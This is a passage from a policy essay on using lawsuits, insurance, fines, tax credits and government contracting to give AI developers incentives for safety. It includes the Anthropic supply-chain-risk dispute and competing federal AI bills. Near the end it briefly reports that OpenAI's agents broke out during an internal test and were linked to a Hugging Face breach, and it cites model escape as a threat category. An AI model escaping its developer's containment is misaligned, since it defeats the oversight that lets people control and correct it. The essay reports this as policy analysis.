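The lawsuits are a plausible cause of the new measures. They concerned the same dangers to young users that the measures addressed, and OpenAI introduced its controls about a month after the Raine family sued. Character.AI restricted minors before it settled and without a verdict against it, so if it acted out of fear of damages, the prospect of having to pay them was enough. But by then both companies also faced a federal inquiry, new state legislation and bad publicity. The Los Angeles Times reports that the lawsuits prompted California politicians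 to pass bills on chatbot safety, so the suits may have changed the companies' behaviour partly by leading to legislation.

OpenAI turned on its watermark by default only where the law required it, which is better evidence about cause. Comparable evidence for liability would be a company protecting minors only where their families could sue. Character.AI and OpenAI made broader changes, which fit several explanations equally well.

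Character.AI's bankruptcy also shows how the judgment-proof problem can arise without a catastrophe. Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* reports that court papers put the company's assets and liabilities at $50–100 million each. It was losing $8–9 million a month and hoped to use the bankruptcy to resolve the remaining private suits and government investigations together. Disney agreed to pay $20 million to license some of Character.AI's technology, enough to cover a little more than two months of losses. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that the chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds," so the suits were at most part of the reason for the bankruptcy. Families who had also sued Google were in a better position, since Google can pay.

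### What courts can do that regulators can't

Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over tort law if they had to pick one. They see lawsuits as a stopgap until adequate rules exist, and as a useful addition afterwards. A court can judge a kind of accident that no regulator foresaw, and an industry may find many courts harder to influence than a single agency. Lawsuits also make safety rules more effective, because breaking a rule is strong evidence of negligence.

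Some think courts are too slow to guide a fast-moving industry on their own. A case can take years, and most viable claims end in a settlement, as families' suits against Character.AI and Google did, so judges get few chances to say what reasonable care requires. Some harms, such as election interference, give no particular person a clear claim.

The threat of damages also has little effect on a company that wrongly believes its model is safe. If two developers have equally dangerous models, the more optimistic one expects to pay less in damages and will be more willing to release its model. A rule requiring the same precautions from everyone avoids this problem.

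In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil rejects a secondary role for liability. He argues that it directly addresses the central problem, that developers impose risks on other people. He agrees that lawsuits can't handle election interference. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether regulators know what to require. They could require a weapons filter that already works and is cheap to run. Weil's case is stronger for safety research, because regulators are much less able to say how many months of it would make the next model safe.

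### Bills on the right to sue

Several proposals in Congress would make it easier to sue AI companies. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and allow several kinds of claims against developers, including strict liability claims. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* explains that deployers would be liable if they substantially modified a system without permission or intentionally misused it. Other deployers could ask the court to dismiss the claims against them if the developer was available and able to pay.

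A draft bill that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026 would also allow negligence and strict liability claims. If a developer and a deployer both contributed to a harm, each could be liable for the full damages, according to *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (Stone, 2026). Victims could then recover the full amount from one if the other went bankrupt.

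Other proposals followed the attacks by AI agents in 2026. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported that Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm done by their agents. Such a law could help people like those who run the charity.

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. It would make a developer civilly and criminally liable if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack and failed to add reasonable safeguards. The phrase "had reason to know" makes it riskier for a developer to avoid testing and then plead ignorance. A developer with reasonable safeguards would owe nothing under this provision for the harm that remained, so Hawley's claim that the bill would give companies "every incentive to keep their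 products safe," quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, is too strong. The bill had not passed by early November.

The political prospects of such bills improved that month. Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress and were preparing legislation on company liability and independent testing, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). President Trump, who has repeatedly rejected additional AI regulation, could still veto the legislation.

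Companies have tried to use contracts to shift responsibility. Dickinson Wright reports that one large AI provider's new terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. A victim who never agreed to those terms could still sue the provider, but the provider might use them to make its customer pay. A small deployer that can't negotiate better terms might then pay for faults that only the developer could have fixed.

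A 2025 bill by Senator Cynthia Lummis would protect developers from some claims over AI tools that professionals such as doctors use, in exchange for information about how the tools work. NBC News reported that the protection would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. The bill is a form of safe harbour, which is legal protection for a company that has met a stated standard. Van der Merwe and colleagues caution that such protection reduces a company's reason to do more than the standard requires, and that it could stop safety practices from improving while the field is still young. If the standard listed only the usual tests, the developer in the bank example would again save nothing in damages by adding the new monitor.

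## Insurance

A company that faces lawsuits may have to pay $50 million in some future year, or nothing. An insurer takes over that uncertain loss in return for a premium, which the company pays every year whether or not anything goes wrong. To set the premium, the insurer estimates how likely a claim is and how large it would be, then adds its own costs and a margin for error. The company must therefore budget this year for a danger that its managers could otherwise put off thinking about.

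Insurance gives AI companies a reason to adopt safety measures only for losses they would otherwise bear. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on proposals for California, argues that insurance probably won't make AI companies bear the costs they cause unless the law makes them liable. For example, if an AI agent overwhelms a charity's website and the charity can't sue, no company needs insurance against the charity's losses.

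Insurers can promote a safety measure in four ways. They can refuse to cover a company that doesn't use it, charge a lower premium to one that does, send inspectors to check that it works, or share the cost of research that no single policyholder would pay for.

### What a lower premium can achieve

Suppose a safety measure halves a 2% yearly chance of a $50 million insured loss. The expected claim (the chance times the amount) falls from $1 million to $500,000 a year, so on expected claims alone, the insurer can cut the yearly premium by at most $500,000. That discount would cover a measure costing $400,000 a year but not one costing $600,000.

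The discount also doesn't reflect any harm above the policy's limit. If the same accident would cause $1 billion of harm, the measure prevents an average of $10 million of harm a year, but an insurer that covers only the first $50 million still saves an average of $500,000 a year.

A condition of cover can have a stronger effect. If a bank will sign a $5 million contract only with an insured supplier, the supplier may well buy the $600,000 measure to keep its cover. Trout, Dattani and Kvist report in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that smaller AI companies already buy insurance to reassure business customers, and that insurers require safeguards in return. The three have a commercial interest in this argument, since Dattani and Kvist founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells AI insurance, and Trout was a consultant to it.

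### When cover weakens care

Insurance can also create moral hazard, which means that a company takes less care because somebody else will bear the loss. The table shows what the measure in the example is worth to a company under different arrangements, before subtracting its cost.

| Company's situation | Yearly gain from the measure |
|---|---|
| No insurance, and enough money to pay for the loss | $500,000 |
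| Full cover, same premium with or without the measure | $0 |
| Same premium either way, but the company pays the first $10 million of any loss | $100,000 |
| Full cover, premium falls in step with expected claims | $500,000 |
| No insurance, and only $5 million in assets | $50,000 |

For a company that can pay for the accident itself, even a perfectly priced policy only restores the incentive it had without insurance. With such a policy, a judgment-proof company like the one in the bottom row would have ten times as much reason to adopt the measure. But it has little reason to buy one, because without the measure it would pay at least $1 million a year to avoid its own expected loss of only $100,000. A government that wanted the company to be insured would probably have to make insurance mandatory.

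Studies of other industries have found that insurance can make policyholders either less careful or more careful. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reviews many of these studies. Its author, Cristian Trout, now works for AIUC, though the company didn't fund the research. He cites a study by Cohen and Dehejia that found strong evidence of moral hazard from car insurance. Jin and Vasserman, by contrast, found that monitoring by insurers made US drivers 30% safer. These drivers had agreed to be monitored in the hope of a discount, and were already safer than average. Pollution insurance appears to have made some companies less careful about small, frequent leaks but more careful about disasters such as oil spills. Trout's explanation is that an insurer that could lose a great deal on one policy has good reason to supervise the policyholder.

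### AI exclusions and specialist cover

By late 2025, AIG, WR Berkley and Great American had each asked US state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary business liability policies, according to *The coverage gap*. WR Berkley's wording would exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover because of an allegation alone. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusion.

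Many US insurers use standard policy wording from the company Verisk, which introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes them. Form CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. CG 40 48 excludes only the last category, so a business would still be covered if its chatbot's bad plumbing advice flooded a customer's kitchen. A third form, CG 35 08, applies to injury and damage from a company's products or completed work.

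Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions across 49 states by mid-2026, but that their actual use has so far been limited. Many ordinary policies still neither mention nor exclude AI. Aon, which earns money by arranging insurance, estimates that such policies cover more than 90% of insured AI risk. An insurer that hasn't priced AI risk separately can't reward a policyholder for reducing it.

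An exclusion ends moral hazard, because the company has to bear the loss again. It also ends any inspections and conditions that came with the cover. This may be a reasonable exchange for a large bank, but a small business with few assets would have little to lose in a big lawsuit and no insurer to supervise it. Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, suggests that companies will want clearer safety standards if insurers withdraw, which is plausible but still a prediction.

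Specialist insurers offer some of the missing cover, each on its own conditions. Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. It agrees on a target accuracy or error rate with the customer and pays if the model misses it (Allen, 2026, *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*). QBE covers fines under the EU's AI Act if the policyholder can show that it followed the Act's governance rules. AIUC offers up to $50 million in cover, and its founders say they are developing their own technical standards and audits.

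These tests don't all encourage the same safety measures. An accuracy target gives a company a reason to make its model reliable for its own purposes, but an accurate model can still harm strangers. Some specialist policies also have large gaps. Bloomberg Law describes policies that cover only a named model used for a declared purpose, and others that exclude "black-box" systems the buyer can't explain, which might rule out most language models if read strictly.

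### The shortage at the top

The largest developers can't buy nearly as much insurance as they might need. In October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that specialist insurers put these companies' potential liabilities in the tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. In the article, which appeared in Hindustan Times as *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, George Lewin-Smith, the head of the AI insurer Testudo, says of cover worth billions that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth." High estimates of the danger help Lewin-Smith sell insurance.

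The developers themselves provide better evidence. Allen cites a 2025 report that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Anthropic warned investors in its 2026 stock market filing that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," may be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable risk in such a filing, so the warning isn't a forecast. But *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance has already failed to pay in full for one loss, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

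OpenAI's $300 million in insurance would cover 0.006% of the losses from the $5 trillion cyberattack that Dean Ball imagined. Its insurers therefore have a financial reason to prevent only the first $300 million of those losses.

A developer can also insure itself through a captive, a subsidiary it owns and funds. Allen reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both explored this. A captive sets money aside for claims, which may help victims. But outside insurers have no reason to check the developer's safety measures unless the captive passes some of the risk on to them.

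### Correlated loss

Insurers have the money to cover much larger risks in other industries, but they are cautious about AI partly because many losses could happen at the same time. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $100,000. If they use different software and their accidents are unrelated, about 100 will make a claim each year, and the insurer can plan on paying roughly $10 million.

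Now suppose that all 10,000 use the same AI model, and that the danger is a single flaw with a 1% chance of surfacing in any year. The expected claim is still $10 million a year. But in most years the insurer pays nothing, and in the year the flaw surfaces it owes $1 billion. These are correlated losses, which tend to occur together because they have a common cause.

The insurer must have access to that $1 billion from the start. If investors want an extra 5% a year for putting it at risk, they add $50 million to the yearly cost of the cover, five times the expected claims. This is why the earlier $500,000 limit applied to expected claims alone. A measure that limits how far a flaw can spread could earn a larger discount. If the developer tried each update on a tenth of its customers and always caught the flaw there, the worst case would fall to $100 million and the investors' charge to $5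 million. (All these numbers are invented.)

Aon's Kevin Kalinich has said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400–500 million at one company but not 1,000 or 10,000 losses from one AI provider's mistake. Insurers withstood a correlated loss from ordinary software in 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world and caused insured losses of $400 million to $1.5 billion. Trout cites early reports that premiums did not rise much afterwards. But most cyber policies have low limits or exclude some kinds of catastrophe, so the incident shows only that insurers can survive a moderately large correlated loss when they have limited their exposure.

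### What a government backstop would change

Some people in the industry want a government backstop, which is a promise to pay for losses too large for insurers. The usual model is US nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made reactor operators strictly liable and combined private insurance with a federal guarantee, as *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) explains. Today insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, the nuclear power companies together cover about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for the rest.

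*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) recommends a similar structure for AI catastrophes. Its authors include staff of AIUC, Aon, QBE, Anthropic and OpenAI, several of which could benefit from it. The report argues that a government backstop would give insurers the confidence to sell more cover, and that the government could demand something in return.

A free government guarantee could seriously weaken developers' incentives to prevent accidents. If an AI accident that would do $100 billion of harm had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, a developer that could pay the whole amount would save an expected $50 million a year by halving that chance. If the industry had to pay only the first $13.5 billion, as in the nuclear system, halving the chance would save the companies and their insurers less than $7 million a year in total, and taxpayers would get most of the benefit.

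Allen proposes a government backstop modelled on US terrorism insurance, and argues that it would cost nothing if private insurers could cope without it. The government would make no payouts in that case, but a developer can take less care as soon as it has the guarantee, years before any payout would be due.

The government could preserve the incentive by charging for its promise. In the example, a fair fee for covering the remaining $86.5 billion would be $86.5 million a year, and halving the risk would halve the fee. To set the fee, the government would have to estimate each developer's chance of causing a catastrophe, as a jury would under Weil's proposal for near misses. A simpler option would be to pay the victims immediately and recover the money from the developer afterwards, as far as its assets allowed.

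### Lessons from cyber insurance

Trout, Dattani and Kvist base their optimism on historical examples, including Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance company in Philadelphia and the laboratory that insurers funded to test electrical products. These examples show that insurers can make a technology safer, but not how often they do, and insurers have a poorer record in the industry most like AI.

Cyber insurance covers losses from hacking and data breaches. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) concludes that cyber insurers' efforts did little to reduce their customers' overall risk. The insurers relied on long questionnaires that missed important technical details, such as how a company had set up its encryption. Insurers that checked more closely risked losing customers to less demanding competitors. Most premiums depended on a company's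 revenue or industry, so better security often earned no discount.

Insurers also learned too little from past cyberattacks. The lawyers they supplied sometimes preferred not to record which safeguards had been in place, in case the victims of a breach used the record in court. Schwarcz and Wolff warn that AI insurers might similarly help clients avoid liability without making their systems any safer.

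Others give a more favourable account. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI website, claims that cyber insurers do lower premiums for companies with good safeguards. Riedenstein credits insurers' caution with standardising multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone. These views are partly compatible with the less favourable ones, because an insurer can successfully insist on one simple safeguard and still know little about a company's overall security.

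Cyber insurance was profitable even in 2017, a year with two major attacks, when claims and related costs came to only 32.4% of premiums. Insurers evidently charged enough in total, but they could have done so without distinguishing careful companies from careless ones.

AI shares most of the features that made cybersecurity difficult for insurers. Companies can keep many incidents quiet, the dangers change quickly, and thousands of businesses depend on a few suppliers. Schwarcz and Wolff add that there is even less agreement about which safeguards work for AI than for cybersecurity. The size of the policies is a more promising difference, at least for developers. Trout reports from conversations with people in the industry that policies above about $100 million get much more of an insurer's attention, and a few leading developers would need policies of at least that size.

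### Lessons from roads and reactors

US car insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959. Allen credits its crash-test ratings with shaping car design for decades, and insurers also lobbied to make airbags compulsory. Trout, Dattani and Kvist say the institute contributed to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century. But the institute existed for only the last four decades of that century, and better roads, seat belts and medical care also saved lives. Its work on crash tests is therefore better evidence of its effect on safety than the long-term fall in deaths.

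AI insurers could set up a similar laboratory and share the cost. But car crashes are frequent and hard to hide, so researchers can compare test results with what happens on the road. A car also changes little while it is on sale, whereas a developer may replace an AI model within months. Car buyers also had reason to care about crash ratings because they would be sitting in the car. A rating of how well an AI agent avoids harming strangers would probably influence fewer purchases.

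The most encouraging precedent for insuring against rare disasters is nuclear power. Insurers formed a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and charges more for those it considers riskier. Trout reports that the pool's ratings broadly agree with assessments by the federal regulator and by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body through which operators inspect each other's plants.

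A 1981 study calculated from premiums that insurers expected a nuclear reactor to suffer serious core damage about once in every 400 years of operation. A government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000 years. A 1992 analysis of actual accidents found that the insurers' estimate was more accurate. This is good evidence that insurers can judge a rare danger from few past accidents. It doesn't show that their premiums made the plants safer, because the federal regulator and the operators' own inspectors were also trying to prevent accidents.

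Like nuclear power, advanced AI involves a few large companies that could all suffer from one company's accident. Under the nuclear industry's pooled liability system, each operator also has to help pay for an accident at another's plant, so it has a reason to want strict inspections everywhere. AI developers might accept peer inspection for similar reasons, but they compete for the same customers and would reveal valuable secrets to their rivals. Allen also points out that the nuclear system covers about a hundred reactors at known sites under one regulator, while businesses have built AI models into millions of processes.

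Trout proposes insuring the few developers instead of everyone who uses their models. He would require developers to buy large amounts of catastrophe cover, preferably from a single mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own. The mutual could borrow experts from its members and would keep the benefits of its own safety research. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through a captive, an insurer that the developer itself owns.

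A mutual would still have to price each developer's risk, which Schwarcz and Wolff doubt insurers can do. Schwarcz and Wolff would start by making companies report AI incidents, and Allen also wants a national incident database. Trout concedes that premiums may at first depend on crude measures such as the size of a company's operations. Such a premium would give a developer a reason to release its models less widely, but it would not reward it for adding a better filter.

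## What governments reward and punish

Governments make rules and punish companies that break them. They also offer tax breaks and buy companies' products, and politicians in power can help or hurt a company without relying on any particular law. These powers can give a developer conflicting incentives. In September 2026, President Trump signed the voluntary White House Accord on safety controls with Anthropic and five other companies. Seven months earlier, he had ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop two restrictions it regarded as safety measures.

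### Fines and the cost of obeying

A fine gives a company a reason to obey the law if the amount, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds what the company would save by disobeying. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. US state laws set much lower limits. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

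The table applies these limits to a hypothetical developer with a turnover of $20 billion. The last column shows how likely a maximum fine would have to be for a $30 million measure, like the one in the first worked example, to pay for itself by avoiding the fine.

| Law | Maximum fine | Chance needed to justify a $30 million measure |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $600 million | 5% |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Too small even at 100% |
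| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million | Too small even at 100% |

Even the EU fine is too small to outweigh the cost of some safety measures. If holding back a new model for six months cost this developer a tenth of its sales in that period, it would lose $1 billion. But the Commission can also restrict or withdraw a model. This is probably the more serious threat, because a developer that earned a quarter of its revenue in Europe would lose up to $5 billion a year if it had to leave.

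California's fines are better matched to what the law requires. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, summarises the main duties as publishing a safety framework and reporting critical incidents, and neither costs anywhere near $30 million. A developer might still hide an embarrassing incident if it expected the publicity to hurt it more than the fine. Developers can also be liable for breaking their own published frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less in the next version.

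Governments have done very little enforcement so far. California's law is less than a year old, New York's has not taken effect, and the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026. Companies do respond to rules before anyone pays a fine, as OpenAI did when it announced its European watermark. But the watermark was fairly cheap, so it is little evidence of whether a developer would accept a long delay.

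### Tax credits for safety research

Governments can pay companies to work on safety instead of compelling them to. *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would give developers a tax credit worth 25% of what they spend on qualifying research. The many qualifying subjects include alignment, security, data privacy and human-AI collaboration. A developer would have to spend more than it did the year before, publish its findings (with sensitive parts removed) and maintain a public policy on managing risk. The group recommends that the credit expire after ten years so that Congress has to review it.

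The credit lowers *C* in the inequality. A company that expects to gain $10 million from a research project would pay for one costing up to $13.3 million, because the government would cover a quarter of it. The $30 million measure would still cost the company $22.5 million. The credit covers only research, so it wouldn't reduce the cost of running a filter or delaying a release.

The size of the benefit also depends on whether the incentive exempts income from tax or directly reduces the tax bill. Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* gives the example of a developer with $1 billion in pre-tax income and $40 million in qualifying research. The developer can exempt income equal to a quarter of its research bill, or $10 million. At the federal corporate rate of 21%, this saves $2.1 million, or about 5% of the research bill. A $10 million tax credit would save the full $10 million.

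With this credit, the government may pay companies for research they would have done anyway. The rule that companies must exceed last year's spending is meant to prevent this, but it helps only partly, because many companies in a fast-growing industry will exceed that figure without trying. Suppose a developer spent $38 million last year and had already planned to spend $40 million this year. If the credit applies to the whole amount, taxpayers pay $10 million and get no extra research. If it applies only to the increase, they waste $500,000.

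Paying only for the increase has its own drawback. A developer that permanently raises its safety research spending from $40 million to $50 million a year would get $2.5 million once and nothing after that, because $50 million would become the new baseline.

*Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) defends such credits as part of a wider set of policies that reward companies for safety instead of punishing them for neglecting it, an approach Arbel calls "catalytic regulation". He thinks leading developers have enough money for safety but choose to spend it elsewhere. He cites OpenAI, which publicly promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured but gave it only 1–2%. When companies devote so little to safety, a subsidy has more room to increase that share. His model is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a tax credit for working on rare diseases. Hundreds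 of drugs for these diseases later won approval, although we can't tell from that number alone how many would have existed without the credit.

Arbel thinks the most serious objection is that a company might relabel work that makes its models more capable as safety work to claim the subsidy. He replies that companies already have every incentive to invest in capabilities, so it would be irrational to design elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy. But I don't think elaborate schemes are the main worry.

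A company could benefit just by counting ordinary product work as safety work on its tax return. Training that makes a model more reliable for paying customers, for example, would fit under "AI safety" on the proposal's list, and tax officials would have trouble proving otherwise.

### The government as a customer

Arbel also proposes rewarding buyers. Under his "AI Safety Usage Credit", a business would get back perhaps 10% of what it spends on an AI service that has passed a safety certification. This could give buyers a reason to care about harm to third parties.

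The coding agent's 1,000 business customers wouldn't pay for a limit on its traffic to other people's websites. If each pays $30,000 a year for the agent, a 10% credit is worth $3,000 per customer, or $3 million in total. The developer could add the limit for $2 million, get certified and raise its price by $2,500, and every customer would still pay less than before. This works only if the certificate requires protection for people who aren't customers. A certificate for accuracy would cost taxpayers just as much but leave the charity's website unprotected.

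The federal government buys AI services, and Arbel suggests that it give companies with good safety records priority for contracts and faster security clearances. But the government can also use its contracts to demand fewer restrictions. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense), ordered his officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. A developer that wanted to sell to the department would have to give up its own restrictions on lawful uses.

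### Anthropic's two restrictions

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how this led to a dispute with Anthropic. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

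In autumn 2025, the department asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions. The company agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. Both restrictions were promises in a contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the department used the model.

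Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. If he refused, the department would either designate the company a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. In early March, the department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

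The government's case is partly about who should decide how a country fights. Joel Thayer, quoted in America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a company may decline the government's business but can't expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations." The department also said it was worried about reliability. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned how a contractor used the model in a military operation, though Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

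These are good reasons for an army to choose another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. They are much weaker reasons to stop a defence contractor from using Claude for non-military work. The two threats in February are also hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated the company as essential to it.

Being blacklisted could cost a developer far more than losing a customer. The $200 million agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, while Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". That is the company's own estimate, made as a litigant, and an injunction in March blocked many of the measures before anyone could test it. But more than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation, and one partner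 had already replaced Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two laws. In April, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing. According to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*, the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a war. The final rulings also went in opposite directions, partly because of the wording of the two laws, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains.

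| | California court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be a supply chain risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may "manipulate" a product |
| Why the government acted | Largely to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Outcome | Designation unlawful | Exclusion upheld, by two votes to one |

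Even the California court accepted that the department may choose its own AI supplier, but it found that the broader penalties violated Anthropic's right to free speech. The D.C. Circuit doubted that the designation had done the company much harm, noting that Anthropic's reported valuation had since risen above $900 billion. The valuation is reasonable evidence that the company can survive, but it might have risen further without the ban.

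The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could affect safety measures well beyond this contract. National Law Review reports that the court counted Anthropic's training of Claude to refuse certain tasks as "manipulating" the product, regardless of the company's motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law with sabotage and deception in mind. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that the next contractor must agree to the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat."

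In October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) gives this one a better chance than most because of the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) considers a rehearing likely.

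The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the government is clearer evidence than the California court's ruling that political pressure can penalise a safety measure. If the D.C. Circuit is right, Anthropic lost its place in the military supply chain because it kept two restrictions. If the California court is right, the company suffered mainly for defending those restrictions in public, and a developer that kept them quietly might have lost only a contract.

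Anthropic kept both restrictions after they became costly, which is the fourth stage of adoption. It could afford to because most of its revenue came from elsewhere. A start-up that depended on military contracts would have faced a much harder choice. If it dropped a restriction, or never proposed one, to avoid the same treatment, the public would probably never hear about it.

### Elections and campaign money

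A company that expects a rule to cost it $100 million a year can rationally spend tens of millions trying to stop it. Donors from the AI industry funded both sides of the debate over AI regulation before the November 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a political fund, campaigned against a patchwork of state rules. It launched in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

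Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. The poll question combined AI and data centres, so some of these voters may have cared more about their electricity bills than about dangerous models. Still, the result weakens one of Arbel's arguments for rewards, which was that binding rules had little political support in Washington. He wrote that in April, and by November members of both parties were competing to propose such rules.

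### The competing federal bills

A federal law would set a common rule for US developers, but its effect on their behaviour would depend partly on whether it overrode stricter state laws. If Congress required a safety audit every two years and a state required one every year, a federal ceiling would cancel the state's rule, while a federal floor would leave developers in that state still needing a yearly audit. The main proposals differ on whether they would override stricter state laws and on who could stop a dangerous model.

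| Proposal | Main duties | Who could stop a model | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Incident reports, independent audits, safety assessments | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | Bars new state duties in these areas |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Keep the ability to shut systems down; report incidents within 15 days | The Department of Homeland Security | Its sponsor opposes a federal ceiling |
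| Anthropic's draft | Tests, safety plans, public reports, outside evaluators | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Overrides some state AI laws |

The FRONTIER Act's treatment of state law may change. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that one of the Act's two lead sponsors, Democrat Lori Trahan, published an outline on 19 November that would make its requirements a minimum that states could exceed, rather than a maximum. The other, Republican Jay Obernolte, had not said whether he would accept this. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a separate group of senators was negotiating a bill in September that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes and would override state laws.

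The Kill Switch Act has the most specific penalties. A developer could owe up to $2 million for each day of a violation, and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Thirty days of defiance would cost $600 million, as much as the maximum EU fine for the developer with a $20 billion turnover. Daily fines suit a shutdown order because each further day of defiance adds to the fine, so the developer always has a financial reason to comply.

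Representative Ted Lieu and a Republican colleague introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but the bill might not have covered that breach. It applies to systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. OpenAI's agents broke out during an internal test, and one of the models was unreleased. A developer would therefore have the weakest legal incentive to contain its newest models before release, when it knows least about them.

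Anthropic's draft bill sets a high bar for suspending a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says the model would have to pose a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Among federal agencies, only the Commerce Department could seek a suspension. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that last provision, since the government had used export controls to take two of its models off the market in June.

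None of these proposals had become law by late November, and Trump could veto any that Congress passed. Lieu wanted a vote on his before the old Congress ended on 3 January.

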